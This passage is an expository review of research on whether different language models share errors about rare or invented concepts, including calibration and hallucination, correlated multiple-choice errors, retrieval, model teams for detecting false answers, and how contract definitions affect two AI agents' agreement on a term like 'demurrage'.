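Some errors may be unavoidable for a model that relies only on its training text. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) considers arbitrary facts that nothing else in the text helps to predict, such as a stranger's birthday.

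Suppose the training text contains 1,000 true statements of people's birthdays, and 200 of them are about people whose birthdays appear only once. Removing one of the 1,000 at random would have a 20% chance of leaving the text without that person's birthday. By the same reasoning, the next true statement someone writes has about a 20% chance of giving a birthday that isn't in the training text. Statisticians call this a Good–Turing estimate.

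A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often things occur. A calibrated model should therefore give about 20% of its probability to birthdays that are missing from its training text. But the training text doesn't show which date belongs to which of these people, and with 365 possible dates, the model will nearly always be wrong. About a fifth of the birthdays it generates should therefore be false, even though every statement in its training text was true.

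The 200 once-seen facts serve to estimate how much the model has not seen, and the model may repeat those 200 correctly. The argument also depends on the model continuing to produce birthdays at the natural rate. A model that declines to answer, or repeats only what it has read, can avoid the errors but loses calibration in this sense.

Invented concepts are the extreme case of rarity, because there is nothing to know about them. In *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) made 62,411 invented concepts from real ones. For technical terms, they spliced words together and swapped the results into existing phrases, so that "nuclear chemistry" became "entermolecule chemistry". For names of events and works, they joined a common pattern to an uncommon phrase, as in "Battle for Wagner". They then discarded any candidate that appeared in Dolma, a 2.6-trillion-token text collection.

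The models often described the invented terms as if they were real. The table shows how often this happened for a subset of the terms.

| Model | Asked whether the term exists | Asked what it means |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 5% | 9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14% | 26% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33% | 87% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7% | 40% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6% | 42% |

Models make up more explanations when a question assumes the term is real than when it asks whether the term exists. The exporter's agent would normally face the first situation, because it would meet an unfamiliar term in a contract that treats the term as real. Larger models did not always make up fewer explanations. Llama 3.3 70B explained 51% of the invented terms, about twice the rate of the 8-billion-parameter Llama.

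Jung and Gonen argue that invented concepts can stand in for rare real ones, which are hard to collect and check in large numbers. They compared invented concepts with rare real ones, which appear at most 15 times in Dolma, and with common ones, which appear at least 500 times. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and set of concepts, the rate at which models declined to answer about invented concepts correlated at 0.78 with the rate for rare concepts and at 0.31 with the rate for common ones.

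The models also refused to answer about rare concepts in much the same ways as about invented ones. Jung and Gonen sorted the refusals into five kinds, including admitting ignorance, suggesting a typing error and asking for context. The median difference in the proportions of each kind was 0.09 between invented and rare concepts and 0.43 between invented and common ones, on a scale from 0 (identical proportions) to 1 (no overlap).

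This is decent evidence about when models decline to answer. It doesn't show whether their answers about rare concepts are right, because the test counts all such answers the same way. It also doesn't show whether two models would invent the same meaning for a term. They might, since both can guess from its parts, and "entermolecule chemistry" suggests something about molecules.

### Guessing and declining

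When models lack the same fact, some may give a wrong answer while others decline to answer. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with a test of factual knowledge called AA-Omniscience. For the questions a model fails to answer correctly, it reports how often the model gives a wrong answer instead of declining. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) reports a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) reports 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

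These rates are not split by rarity, so they don't show whether a model guesses more about obscure subjects than about familiar ones. They also don't give the overall share of wrong answers. For example, a model that answers 80% of questions correctly and guesses on 59% of the rest is wrong on about 12% of all questions.

The spread still matters when two agents encounter an unfamiliar term. If one guesses and the other declines, anyone who reads both answers can at least see the difference, but if both guess, they may seem to agree.

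### Giving the model something to read

A model can also look a fact up. *When Not to Trust Language Models* tested GPT-3 with one Wikipedia paragraph added to each PopQA question. The added paragraph corrected 17% of the answers but made another 10% wrong. It contained the right answer in 88% of the cases where it helped and 14% of those where it hurt. Looking facts up helped most with obscure entities, where a 2.7-billion-parameter model with a search tool outscored GPT-3 without one.

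Kandpal and colleagues found that when they gave models the correct paragraph, accuracy was higher on rare questions than on common ones, the reverse of the usual pattern. Retrieving text with an ordinary search program also removed most of the disadvantage of rare questions, although the program found the right text slightly less often for them.

Retrieval has improved since then. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) tested several commercial chatbots on fresh news over 14 days. Average accuracy was 88%, and the best models reached about 95%. On a similar test in 2022, the best systems with retrieval scored about 60%. Fresh news is like a rare fact because the model has seen little or nothing about it in training. But many outlets report the same event, while an obscure entity may have only one page about it, or share its name with something better known.

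Jung and Gonen noticed that chatbots with web search often declined to explain an invented concept, probably because the search found nothing. They warn that a chatbot may still give a false explanation of a rare real term when the search returns a few pages. Some organisations also cannot let a model search the web, for privacy or security reasons.

Two models can also disagree because they retrieve different documents. If both read a definition of demurrage in the charter itself, they hardly need what they learned in training. But if one finds a shipbroker's glossary and the other finds a container line's price list, their answers differ even though each has a source.

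## Whether models make the same errors on rare cases

Models give more wrong answers about obscure things than about well-known ones. This doesn't show that they differ from one another on obscure things, because two models can make the same mistake. When models choose from a list of options, they share far more wrong answers than chance would produce, whereas their mistakes should look unrelated if rare knowledge were specific to each model. Their errors seem to vary more when they answer in their own words. Hardly any of the evidence separates rare subjects from common ones.

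### Measuring shared errors

Researchers measure shared errors by taking the questions that two models both get wrong and counting how often the models give the same wrong answer. Counting agreement on all questions would be misleading, because two accurate models agree on most of them by being right.

Suppose a test offers four meanings of "demurrage", one right and three wrong. If two models each pick a wrong answer at random, they have a one in three chance of picking the same one. With ten options, the chance is one in nine.

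But wrong options are seldom equally tempting. Suppose that each model, when it is wrong, picks the meaning from container shipping 80% of the time and each of the other two wrong meanings 10% of the time. Even if the models choose independently, their wrong answers match at a rate of

$$0.8^2+0.1^2+0.1^2=0.66$$

A rate well above one in three may therefore mean only that one option looks right to anyone who doesn't know the answer. The exporter would still have a problem, since both agents would probably use the same wrong meaning. But the match would be weak evidence that the models have similar representations.

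### Multiple-choice tests

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses models' answers from two public leaderboards, both of which have exam-style questions on many subjects.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same answer when both are wrong | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 0.42 | 0.13 |

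The rates differ mainly because most of the Hugging Face questions have ten options. If we rescale the rates so that chance is 0 and perfect agreement is 1, they become 0.40 and 0.34. Almost every pair of models agreed more often than expected by chance. One pair from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues know of no public connection between the two.

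Having the same developer raised the rate by only 0.02 on HELM and 0.07 on Hugging Face. When both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average, the regressions predict a rate about 0.14 higher on HELM and 0.05 higher on Hugging Face.

One possible reason is that accurate models fail mainly on questions that are unusually hard or have a tempting wrong option. An error in the answer key would have the same effect, because good models would all give the right answer and be marked wrong.

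Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, checked whether difficulty explains the trend. Their measure compares the agreement between two models, $c_{\text{obs}}$, with the agreement expected from two independent models that are equally accurate, $c_{\text{exp}}$:

$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

For example, two independent models that each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly would agree on $0.8^2+0.2^2/3=0.65$ of them. If they agree on 0.75, $\kappa$ is 0.28. The full measure uses the probability a model gives to every option, not just its top choice.

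Goel and colleagues compared 130 models and found that more accurate models were more similar to models of comparable accuracy from other developers. They then grouped the questions by how many models answered them correctly. Similarity was roughly level across the groups and only slightly higher for the hardest questions, so difficulty probably explains little of the trend. But they calculated chance agreement by assuming that all wrong options are equally likely to be chosen, so some of the similarity could still come from wrong options that seem more plausible than others.

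Training models to follow instructions seems to make them more alike. The similarity between Falcon3 7B and Llama 3.1 8B was 0.04 for the base versions and 0.17 for the versions with this training. Goel and colleagues suggest that developers may use similar instruction data.

Neither study splits its results by rarity. A test of Colombian law comes closer to measuring errors on rare cases, since the subject probably makes up a small part of most training sets. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models failed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

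At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, and the study concludes that the models collectively have the knowledge. But if 15 models guessed at random on four-option questions, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time, so the 98.4% figure is little evidence that some model knew each answer. The study also doesn't compare obscure points of Colombian law with familiar ones.

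### Questions about invented concepts

Jung and Gonen showed that models often explain invented terms as if they were real, but they did not show whether two models would invent the same meaning. *Shared Imagination* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) tested something similar with multiple-choice questions. One model made up a concept, wrote a question about it with four options and marked one as correct. Another model then answered the question with the options in a new order. For example, one question was which celestial event heralds the return of a sage in the "Zorban faith".

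The researchers used 13 models and 8,840 questions on 17 subjects. The models chose the marked answer 54% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The rate rose to 86% when the model that wrote the question had first written a paragraph about the concept, even though the model answering the question never saw that paragraph.

Part of this success comes from clues in the options. For most of the models that wrote questions, the marked answer was the longest option in over half of the questions based on a paragraph. Zhou and colleagues also used four open models to find the option most probable as a direct reply. This option matched the marked answer about a third of the time for questions without a paragraph and about half the time for questions with one. Neither clue fully explains the results. Three AI researchers who guessed at 340 of the questions did much worse than the models.

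Most language models from before ChatGPT scored near chance, including one with 20 billion parameters. The base versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B did about as well as the versions trained to follow instructions. Zhou and colleagues therefore suspect that the similarity comes from the text used in pretraining, the main stage of training, but they could not test this because most developers don't publish that text.

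Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, found related evidence in creative writing. They trained the base version of Llama 3.1 8B to follow instructions, on a training set that included one metaphor comparing time to a sandwich. When they asked the model for metaphors about time, 48% of its answers compared time to a river. The single example had not replaced the model's existing preference for the river comparison.

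These results suggest that models can have similar preferences even when there are no facts to know. But in the test by Zhou and colleagues, models only had to recognise an answer that another model had written. Their answers could differ far more if they had to explain an unfamiliar term from scratch.

### Falling back on a better-known answer

Models might make the same errors about rare things because they substitute the same well-known alternatives. *The Alignment Paradox* provides some evidence that small models often lack the right answer and have to substitute another. In 35% of Mistral-7B's confident errors about obscure entities, the start of the right answer was not among the 100 most probable tokens, compared with less than 8.3% for better-known entities. Kandpal and colleagues found that the same facts tend to be common in different training sets, so two models may well have the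 same alternatives available.

In *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested whether models prefer well-known wrong answers. They kept each question and its right answer fixed but changed the wrong options, using Wikipedia page views to measure how well known each one was. In one case, a model chose Marguerite of Valois over the right answer, Marie de' Medici, whose page has fewer views.

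When all three wrong options were better known than the right one, 99.8% of the errors went to a better-known option. Any wrong choice in this design would be better known, so accuracy is more informative than that percentage.

| Model | Accuracy when the wrong options are less known | Accuracy when they are better known |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 67.3% | 58.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.6% | 55.4% |
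| Llama 3 8B | 44.9% | 45.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 41.8% | 42.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 31.0% | 33.6% |

Better-known wrong options lowered the two strongest models' scores by about nine percentage points but did not lower the small models' scores. Abdallah and colleagues suggest that some famous names are easy to rule out because they have little to do with the question. However, small models scored 3 to 6 points lower when one very famous wrong option appeared beside two moderately known ones than when the wrong options were random.

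In another version, the right answer was "None of the above". Models chose it only 11% of the time and chose the most famous name 34% of the time. The other two options, both obscure names, must have received about 28% each. Fame therefore gave a name only a modest advantage, and the larger problem was that models rarely rejected all the names.

The study doesn't report whether different models chose the same wrong option. Frequency may not fully explain what models default to. In a preliminary analysis, Fortier and colleagues could not use word frequency in pretraining text alone to predict which metaphors the models used most.

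### Blind spots in image models

Bohacek, Fel and colleagues (2025) relate image models' errors to rarity in *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders*. They had four models generate images from the captions of 10,000 real images, then used a sparse autoencoder to measure how strongly each of 32,000 visual concepts appeared in the real and the generated images. A concept's score is near 0 if a model mostly leaves it out, 0.5 if the concept appears as strongly as in the real images, and near 1 if the model exaggerates it.

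Concepts that were rare in the real images tended to have larger errors, especially when the models left them out. Bohacek and colleagues checked whether the models had the same blind spots by correlating the scores of Stable Diffusion 1.5 with those of the other three.

| Compared with Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.82 |
| Kandinsky | 0.46 |
| PixArt | 0.41 |

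All four models were trained on LAION-5B, a large collection of web images with captions, yet the two from the same family were far more alike than any other pair. Every model failed to reproduce the blank white areas of documents, but only Kandinsky failed to draw pans.

The method produces some correlation because all four models' scores depend on the same average over real images. If bird feeders appeared in many of those images but few of the captions, every model would seem to leave them out. Even if the models had no blind spots, independent errors of equal size in the averages would produce a correlation of about 0.5. The figures for Kandinsky and PixArt are therefore weak evidence of shared blind spots, though the 0.82 is well above 0.5.

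Such errors are also largest for concepts that appear in only a few of the 10,000 images, which may explain part of the link between rarity and error. The correlations cover all concepts together, so they don't show whether the models agree more on rare ones.

### Free answers

Models that write their own answers aren't limited to three possible errors. *The Detectability Gap* (Darshan, A and colleagues, 2026) tested four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on questions from three sets, including PopQA's questions about obscure entities. The researchers took three answers from each model for each question and counted an error when all three were wrong. If at least two of the wrong answers matched, they put the question in a "hard regime". A common way to detect false answers is to check whether a model contradicts itself, and matching errors can evade that check.

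| Model | Share of errors in the hard regime, across the three sets |
|---|---|
| LLaDA 8B | 65% to 77% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62% to 67% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 59% to 77% |
| Dream 7B | 16% to 30% |

LLaDA and Dream also answered the same 600 questions. They were both right or both wrong on 90% of them, compared with the 53% we would expect from their accuracy alone, so they mostly failed on the same questions.

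But LLaDA and Dream often failed in different ways. On 57% of the 347 questions that both got wrong, one model repeated an answer and the other did not. If the question had no influence on whether a model repeated an answer, the figure would be about 61%, so repetition seems to depend mostly on the model. For example, when asked for Dickens's unfinished last novel, LLaDA answered *Bleak House* three times, while Dream gave three different wrong answers.

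Both models repeated an answer on only 67 of the 347 questions they both got wrong, so they could have consistently made the same mistake on at most 19% of them. This is the best evidence here that errors are specific to each model, although the two models largely lacked the same knowledge.

Darshan and colleagues did not compare one model's wrong answers with the other's, so the true rate of shared errors is unknown. The result may not apply to ordinary language models, because LLaDA and Dream are diffusion models, which fill in a whole text over many steps. The share of errors in the hard regime also depends on what counts as the same answer, and it ranged from 7% to 56% under a stricter rule.

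On PopQA, the popularity of a question's subject did not explain which errors fell into the hard regime. Models may still fall back on popular answers, since a question about an obscure subject can have a popular wrong answer. For example, LLaDA answered three times that Masahito Noto, a footballer, plays baseball. A model that has learned little about Noto could easily guess baseball from the Japanese name.

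Models can also share errors in free answers to science problems. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) examined six problems on which four models agreed on an answer that the key marked wrong. Two of the answers were right but in a different format. In the other four, the models made the same mistake for the same reason. For instance, all of them named the right chemical product but left out the same details of its three-dimensional structure.

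When models answer freely, their errors seem to differ if many guesses are plausible and to match if one mistake is much more natural than the others. Two models could both mistakenly read "demurrage" in its container-shipping sense, but give different wrong birthplaces for an obscure harbour master.

### Comparing models to detect false answers

If models make different mistakes, comparing them should expose some false answers. Till, Smeaton and colleagues (2025), in *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations*, tested this with teams drawn from 15 models. They collected about 40 answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning and chose the largest group. As a warning sign, they calculated the entropy of the groups, where $p_i$ is the share of answers in group $i$:

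$$-\sum_i p_i\log p_i$$

If one model gives the same wrong answer 40 times, the entropy of the answers is zero, so it gives no warning of the error. If half of the answers come from a second model that always gives a different answer, the entropy rises to 0.69. But if the second model makes the same mistake, the entropy stays at zero.

For 586 teams of strong, evenly matched models, the team's answer was on average 3.7% more accurate than that of its median member and 1.3% more accurate than that of its best member. Each member had as many attempts as the whole team. Teams also scored 5.6% higher than their median member and 1.8% higher than their best member on a measure of how well entropy separated right answers from wrong ones. These modest gains show that the models' errors were not identical. Nearly all the tests were multiple choice, and none sorted its questions by rarity.

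Teams of stronger models gained more reliably, which seems to conflict with the finding that more accurate models share more errors. Till and colleagues suggest that a strong model also repeats its own mistakes more consistently, so checking it against itself exposes fewer of them. A second model can then help even if it shares many of the first one's errors. The models' vote on Colombian law may have done worse because weaker models outvoted the best one.

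### How much agreement says about truth

Agreement is weaker evidence about rare things even if models share errors there no more often than elsewhere. Suppose that two models each answer a question correctly with probability $a$, independently of each other, and that they give the same answer at a rate $s$ when both are wrong. The chance that an answer they agree on is right is then

$$\frac{a^2}{a^2+(1-a)^2 s}$$

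The table compares a well-known subject, on which each model is right 90% of the time, with an obscure one, on which each is right 40% of the time.

| Same answer when both are wrong | Agreed answer right, well-known subject | Agreed answer right, obscure subject |
|---|---|---|
| 5%, as when free answers scatter | 99.9% | 90% |
| One in three, chance with four options | 99.6% | 57% |
| 60%, the average on HELM | 99.3% | 43% |

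Shared errors hardly matter for well-known subjects, because the models are seldom both wrong. But for obscure subjects, the value of agreement as evidence depends almost entirely on how often the models share errors. Researchers have not measured how that rate varies with rarity.

A model's agreement with itself also seems to be better evidence of correctness when a question has many possible answers. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, sampled 50 answers per question from versions of GPT-4.1. The share of matching answers correlated with correctness at 0.20 to 0.38 on four-option science questions and at 0.31 to 0.59 on mathematics problems with a thousand possible answers. The subjects also differ, so the number of possible answers may not be the only cause. When at least 80% of the full-size model's answers to a science question matched, the majority answer was still wrong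 48% of the time. In a smaller check, GPT and two Claude models shared confident wrong answers more often than their overall patterns of answers would predict. Ding did not see this clearly for the largest Claude model.

Choosing models from different families helps less than one might expect. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that models acting as judges share about as many errors across providers as within one. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why even a real difference between families may achieve little. If two models accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their errors have correlation $\rho$, both accept the same false claim at a rate of

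$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}\sqrt{p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Suppose that two models each accept 20% of false claims. If the correlation between their errors falls from 0.36 to 0.26, the share of false claims that both accept falls from 9.8% to 8.2%. If the correlation stays at 0.36 but each model accepts only 15% of false claims, that share falls from 9.8% to 6.8%.

The researchers measured similar figures in 15 open models, using simple classifiers that use a model's representations to judge whether a claim is true. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate of shared false claims fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, that rate rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

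Gorbett and colleagues also propose a way to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They give both models two claims of which exactly one is true, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. This exposed 30% to 78% of the false claims that both models accepted in their written answers, depending on the models and questions. But it can't detect a mistake that both models make consistently. If both agents accept that the charter's demurrage is a charge on containers and reject that it is a payment for delaying the ship, the test misses their error.

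## Rare terms in agreements between AI agents

Disagreement over rare concepts matters most for a contract if its key terms are rare in training data and the agents must rely on training to interpret them. Neither condition always holds, because many contract terms are ordinary words with special meanings and a contract can define its terms.

### The skew of specialist vocabularies

Specialist vocabularies also contain many terms that are rarely used. In *SNOMED CT Concept Recommendation from Masked Clinical Context*, Noori (2026) used hospital notes that medically trained people had labelled with codes from SNOMED CT, a large standard list of medical concepts. The 204 training notes contained 5,317 different concepts, of which 52% appeared in only one note and 66% in at most two.

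Noori then tested how well a program could identify a concept from the surrounding text. The program hid the concept's name, took up to 350 characters on either side, and ranked all 5,317 concepts by how well that text matched each concept's contexts in the training notes.

| Training notes with the concept | Test cases | Right code in the top ten | Median rank of the right code |
|---|---|---|---|
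| 1 or 2 | 1,641 | 7.7% | 991 |
| 3 to 10 | 2,739 | 16.6% | 174 |
| More than 10 | 8,429 | 43.9% | 14 |

The rarest group makes up two-thirds of the vocabulary but only 13% of the test cases. The program represents each concept by the average of its training contexts, so the argument that noise shrinks with more examples applies more directly to it than to a neural network.

This program is a recommender trained on a small set of notes, not a language model, and Noori did not test whether two systems agree. A concept that is rare in 204 hospital notes may be common on the web, and an agent reading a contract would normally see the term itself. The study is good evidence that specialist vocabularies are skewed, but weak evidence about how current models handle them.

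Contract terms are often common words with rare meanings. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, collected 2,174 terms and their definitions from 303 commercial contracts, about seven per contract. Their examples include "Products", "Trademarks" and "Term". In one distribution agreement, "Trademarks" covers only the names listed in an exhibit, so the distributor has no duty to report misuse of a similar name that isn't on the list. This meaning may exist in only one document, so counting how often the word occurs in training text would not identify the term as a risk.

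### When the agreement defines its terms

Wu and Xiao tested how well a written definition can make up for what a model did not learn in training. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without the relevant definition. Some questions used invented vocabularies for a trading desk and a restaurant group, so they could control whether each term was a common word with a new meaning, an invented word, or a word in its usual sense. The table shows how often two models were wrong without a definition.

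| Type of term | DeepSeek V4 Flash | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Common word with a new meaning | 44% | 37% |
| Invented word | 25% | 13% |
| Word in its usual sense | 15% | 4% |

Although invented words are the rarest possible words, they caused fewer errors than common words given new definitions. A model has no established meaning for an unfamiliar word, so it has to rely on the context. "Demurrage" is both uncommon and ambiguous, so it has some of both problems.

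The same results give a rough estimate of how often the two models disagreed. Of the 456 questions, GPT-6 Astra got 83 wrong and DeepSeek got 130 wrong, including about 65 of the same ones. One model was right and the other wrong on about 83 questions, so they disagreed on at least 18% of the total. When the researchers added a short definition based on the source, the two models made 8 and 13 errors, so they disagreed on at most 21 questions, or 5%.

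Definitions would probably help less in real agreements than they did in these questions, because in 69% of the questions a program could pick the right answer just by finding the option that shared the most words with the definition. On the 143 questions where this method failed, the definition still lowered DeepSeek's error rate from 31% to 9%.

The improvement was smaller on 1,500 questions about real contracts, where the researchers deliberately included many hard ones. The contract's own definition raised GPT-5.6 Terra's accuracy from 79% to 84%. It corrected 163 of the 320 wrong answers, but 83 right answers became wrong. Some definitions depend on other parts of a contract, such as an exhibit that the model can't see. The questions and answer key may also be flawed, because a model drafted both. When two other models checked 20 of the contract questions, both confirmed the key for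 only 13. On a separate set of 671 questions built around contract definitions, the definitions' original wording raised accuracy from 77% to 98%. Definitions seem to help most when the question depends directly on what they state.

Models also differ in how reliably they follow a definition. Wu and Xiao used 1,244 questions from an earlier test in which the prompt redefines a word. GPT-6 Astra followed the new meaning 99.8% of the time and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 63%, so the two must have disagreed on at least 36% of the questions even though both had the same definition.

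Text after a definition can weaken it. In *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026) told a model to interpret one word as another, then measured how it completed a sentence. After an instruction to read "letter" as "mouse", for example, the model tended to choose "letter" as the thing a cat chased. But when one ordinary sentence about a mouse followed the instruction, the model preferred "mouse" again. Without the instruction, such sentences had little effect. The pattern held on average across 870 word pairs, but the study used only one 14-billion-parameter model, which answered without intermediate reasoning. A stronger model might keep to the definition. Still, a charter that defines "demurrage" in one clause and uses it loosely in another gives its readers conflicting evidence.

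Defining a term can also move the dispute to a word in the definition. *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an insurance policy that covers "escape of water", defined as a sudden flow of water from an internal source, such as a burst pipe. In the example, a sculptor's bathtub cracks and leaks paint. GPT-4 strongly favoured saying that the policy covers the damage, but only 17% of people thought it did. The study tested 138 such cases on 15 models, most small and all now old, with nine versions of each question. A model gave the same judgment on all nine versions in only 9 of the 2,070 combinations of model and case. Current models may be more consistent, but they still have to interpret the ordinary words in a definition.

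### Learning a new meaning while reasoning

A model's representation of a word can change as the model works with a new meaning for it. Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026), in *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, studied QwQ-32B, which writes thousands of words of reasoning before it answers. They gave it puzzles about stacking blocks, with prompts that explained what each action does. They then replaced the names of the actions with 15 different sets of unrelated words, such as "attack" for "pick up", and kept the rules the same.

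Every 200 tokens, the researchers averaged the model's vectors for each renamed action and subtracted the average over all the actions to isolate what distinguished each one. The vectors for the same action under different names became more similar as the model reasoned, until the similarity levelled off at about 7,000 tokens. By then, the vector for "attack" was more similar to those for the other words for picking up a block than to those for words for other actions.

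The change also seemed to help the model, which solved more puzzles when the researchers inserted vectors averaged across the different names into an early stage of its reasoning. The gain reached about ten percentage points in some cases but was smaller on average. This supports the view that a word's frequency in training matters less once a model has reasoned with its definition for a while.

However, the new names still cut QwQ-32B's accuracy sharply, from 96% of puzzles solved with the usual names to 35% with the first set of replacements. Accuracy ranged from 5% to 47% across the replacement sets, and was lowest when the new words suggested a coherent activity of their own, such as planting and harvesting. As in Wu and Xiao's test, a familiar meaning interfered. The study compares names within a single model, on one puzzle with four actions. Two different models might each settle on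 a consistent meaning for "demurrage" without settling on the same one. QwQ-32B also needed several thousand tokens of reasoning to adjust to the new names, which an agent that answers quickly may never produce.

### Disagreement over contracts and technical terms

In tests, several AI models often disagreed about contracts, though not necessarily because of rare words. In *A Benchmark for Gap and Overlap Analysis*, Mridul, Kapa and Seneviratne (2026) asked ChatGPT-5.3, Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 how ten invented life insurance contracts apply to 58 situations. For each of the 580 combinations, the models could answer "covered", "denied" or "not applicable".

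| Result | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| All three gave the right answer | 48.8% |
| Two of the three were right | 35.0% |
| All three gave the same wrong answer | 5.7% |
| All three gave different answers | 1.0% |
| Other mixed results | 9.5% |

All three models gave the same answer in just over half the cases, and that answer was right about 90% of the time. More than three-quarters of all errors occurred where the right answer was "not applicable". For example, one contract has no clause about loans, and all three models concluded that it denies the policyholder a loan. Many of the errors were therefore about how to interpret a missing clause rather than about obscure insurance vocabulary.

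Models can also disagree about whether a proposed definition is acceptable. In *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology*, Ejaz, Peña and Herbold (2026) showed models 4,618 definitions from an international standard and asked whether each was correct. Claude Opus 4.6 accepted 75% of them, while GPT-5.2 without reasoning accepted only 16%, so the two must have disagreed on at least 58%. Part of this disagreement comes from a difference in strictness. With reasoning, GPT-5.2 still rejected two-thirds of the definitions, but in 31 of 50 rejections the researchers examined, its criticism was accurate but its standard was too high. Two agents might therefore argue over the wording of a definition even if they would apply the term the same way.

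None of these studies breaks down disagreement between models by how common the terms are. Wu and Xiao come closest, because they tested whether a term's frequency predicts which questions a single model gets wrong. Frequency scored between 0.51 and 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and it scored lowest on the real contracts. But they couldn't count how often each term occurred in the models' training data, and they did not report whether the models disagreed more about rare terms. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared ten models on 123 contracts and divided some of its results by answer type, statement type and contract length, but not by word frequency.

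### How many questions a test needs

The exporter's firm could test the two agents itself. Suppose it writes 1,000 questions about what terms mean, choosing the terms in proportion to how often they appear in its documents. Rare terms account for 2% of the questions, and the agents' answers match on every question.

If the true rate of disagreement is $p$, the chance of seeing no disagreement in $n$ independent questions is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with the result, at the usual 95% confidence level, is the one for which this chance is 5%:

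$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For all 1,000 questions, $p$ is 0.3%, but for the 20 about rare terms, it is 14%. If the agents disagreed on one rare term in ten, they would still have a 12% chance of agreeing on all 20. The perfect result therefore shows that disagreement is rare overall, but it could still be frequent on the rare terms that worried the firm.

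| Questions on rare terms, all with the same answer | Highest plausible rate of disagreement | Total questions needed if 2% are on rare terms |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 1,000 |
| 59 | 5% | 2,950 |
| 299 | 1% | 14,950 |

Choosing 299 rare terms deliberately takes much less work than writing almost 15,000 questions to get enough of them by chance. If the agents disagree once, the firm needs 473 questions on rare terms, with no second disagreement, to keep the limit at 1%.

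Even low rates of disagreement matter because a contract can contain many rare terms. With ten rare terms and an independent 1% chance of disagreement on each, the chance of at least one disagreement is about 10%. At 14% per term, it is 78%.

The calculation assumes that the questions are independent, so they should concern 299 different terms. Asking 30 questions about each of ten terms would reveal a lot about those terms but much less about rare terms in general. For a single contract, though, that may be the better test. The firm already knows which terms the contract uses, so it can write many situations for each one. The result gives an upper limit on how often the agents would disagree in situations like those tested.

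The firm should also ask each question more than once. When Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Terra each of 30 questions twelve times, it gave the same answer every time for only 24 of them. Two agents may therefore disagree because one of them is inconsistent, and a single matching answer may be luck. The firm also has to check whether the answers are correct, since the agents can agree by making the same mistake.

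### Ways to fix the meaning

The firm and the shipowner also have at least four ways to reduce the need for the agents to agree from memory.

| Remedy | What it gives both agents | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Written definition | the same wording | an agent may not see it, or may apply it differently |
| Shared identifier | the same entry in a standard list | an agent may choose the wrong entry |
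| Common reference source | the same text for many terms | the source may not fit this contract |
| Agreed test cases | the same answers in specific situations | other situations remain open |

**Written definitions** have the best evidence behind them, but the parties must agree on the text. If each agent explains the term to itself, the benefit nearly disappears. In Wu and Xiao's invented vocabularies, the source's definition raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 70% to 97%. The model's own explanation raised it only to 71%, because it corrected 86 answers but made 79 correct ones wrong.

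Both agents also need the definition in their input. When Wu and Xiao used search software to pick passages from the contracts, it included the relevant definition only 29% to 44% of the time. Letting an agent look up a definition only when it reports low confidence would be risky, because DeepSeek's stated confidence was no better than guessing at identifying its errors on redefined common words. It is safer to supply the definition of every defined term a clause uses.

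Shared identifiers remove the ambiguity of a word with several meanings. If the exporter's agent sends the code for demurrage under a charter, the other agent cannot mistake it for container charges, provided that it looks the code up. The exporter's agent still has to choose the right code, though. Noori's results suggest that this step can be hardest for rare concepts, although an agent that can see the term should do better than a program that can't. The list of codes also needs an entry for the concept. In Noori's test notes, 31% of the different concepts had never appeared in the training notes, so a list built only from the training notes would have lacked them.

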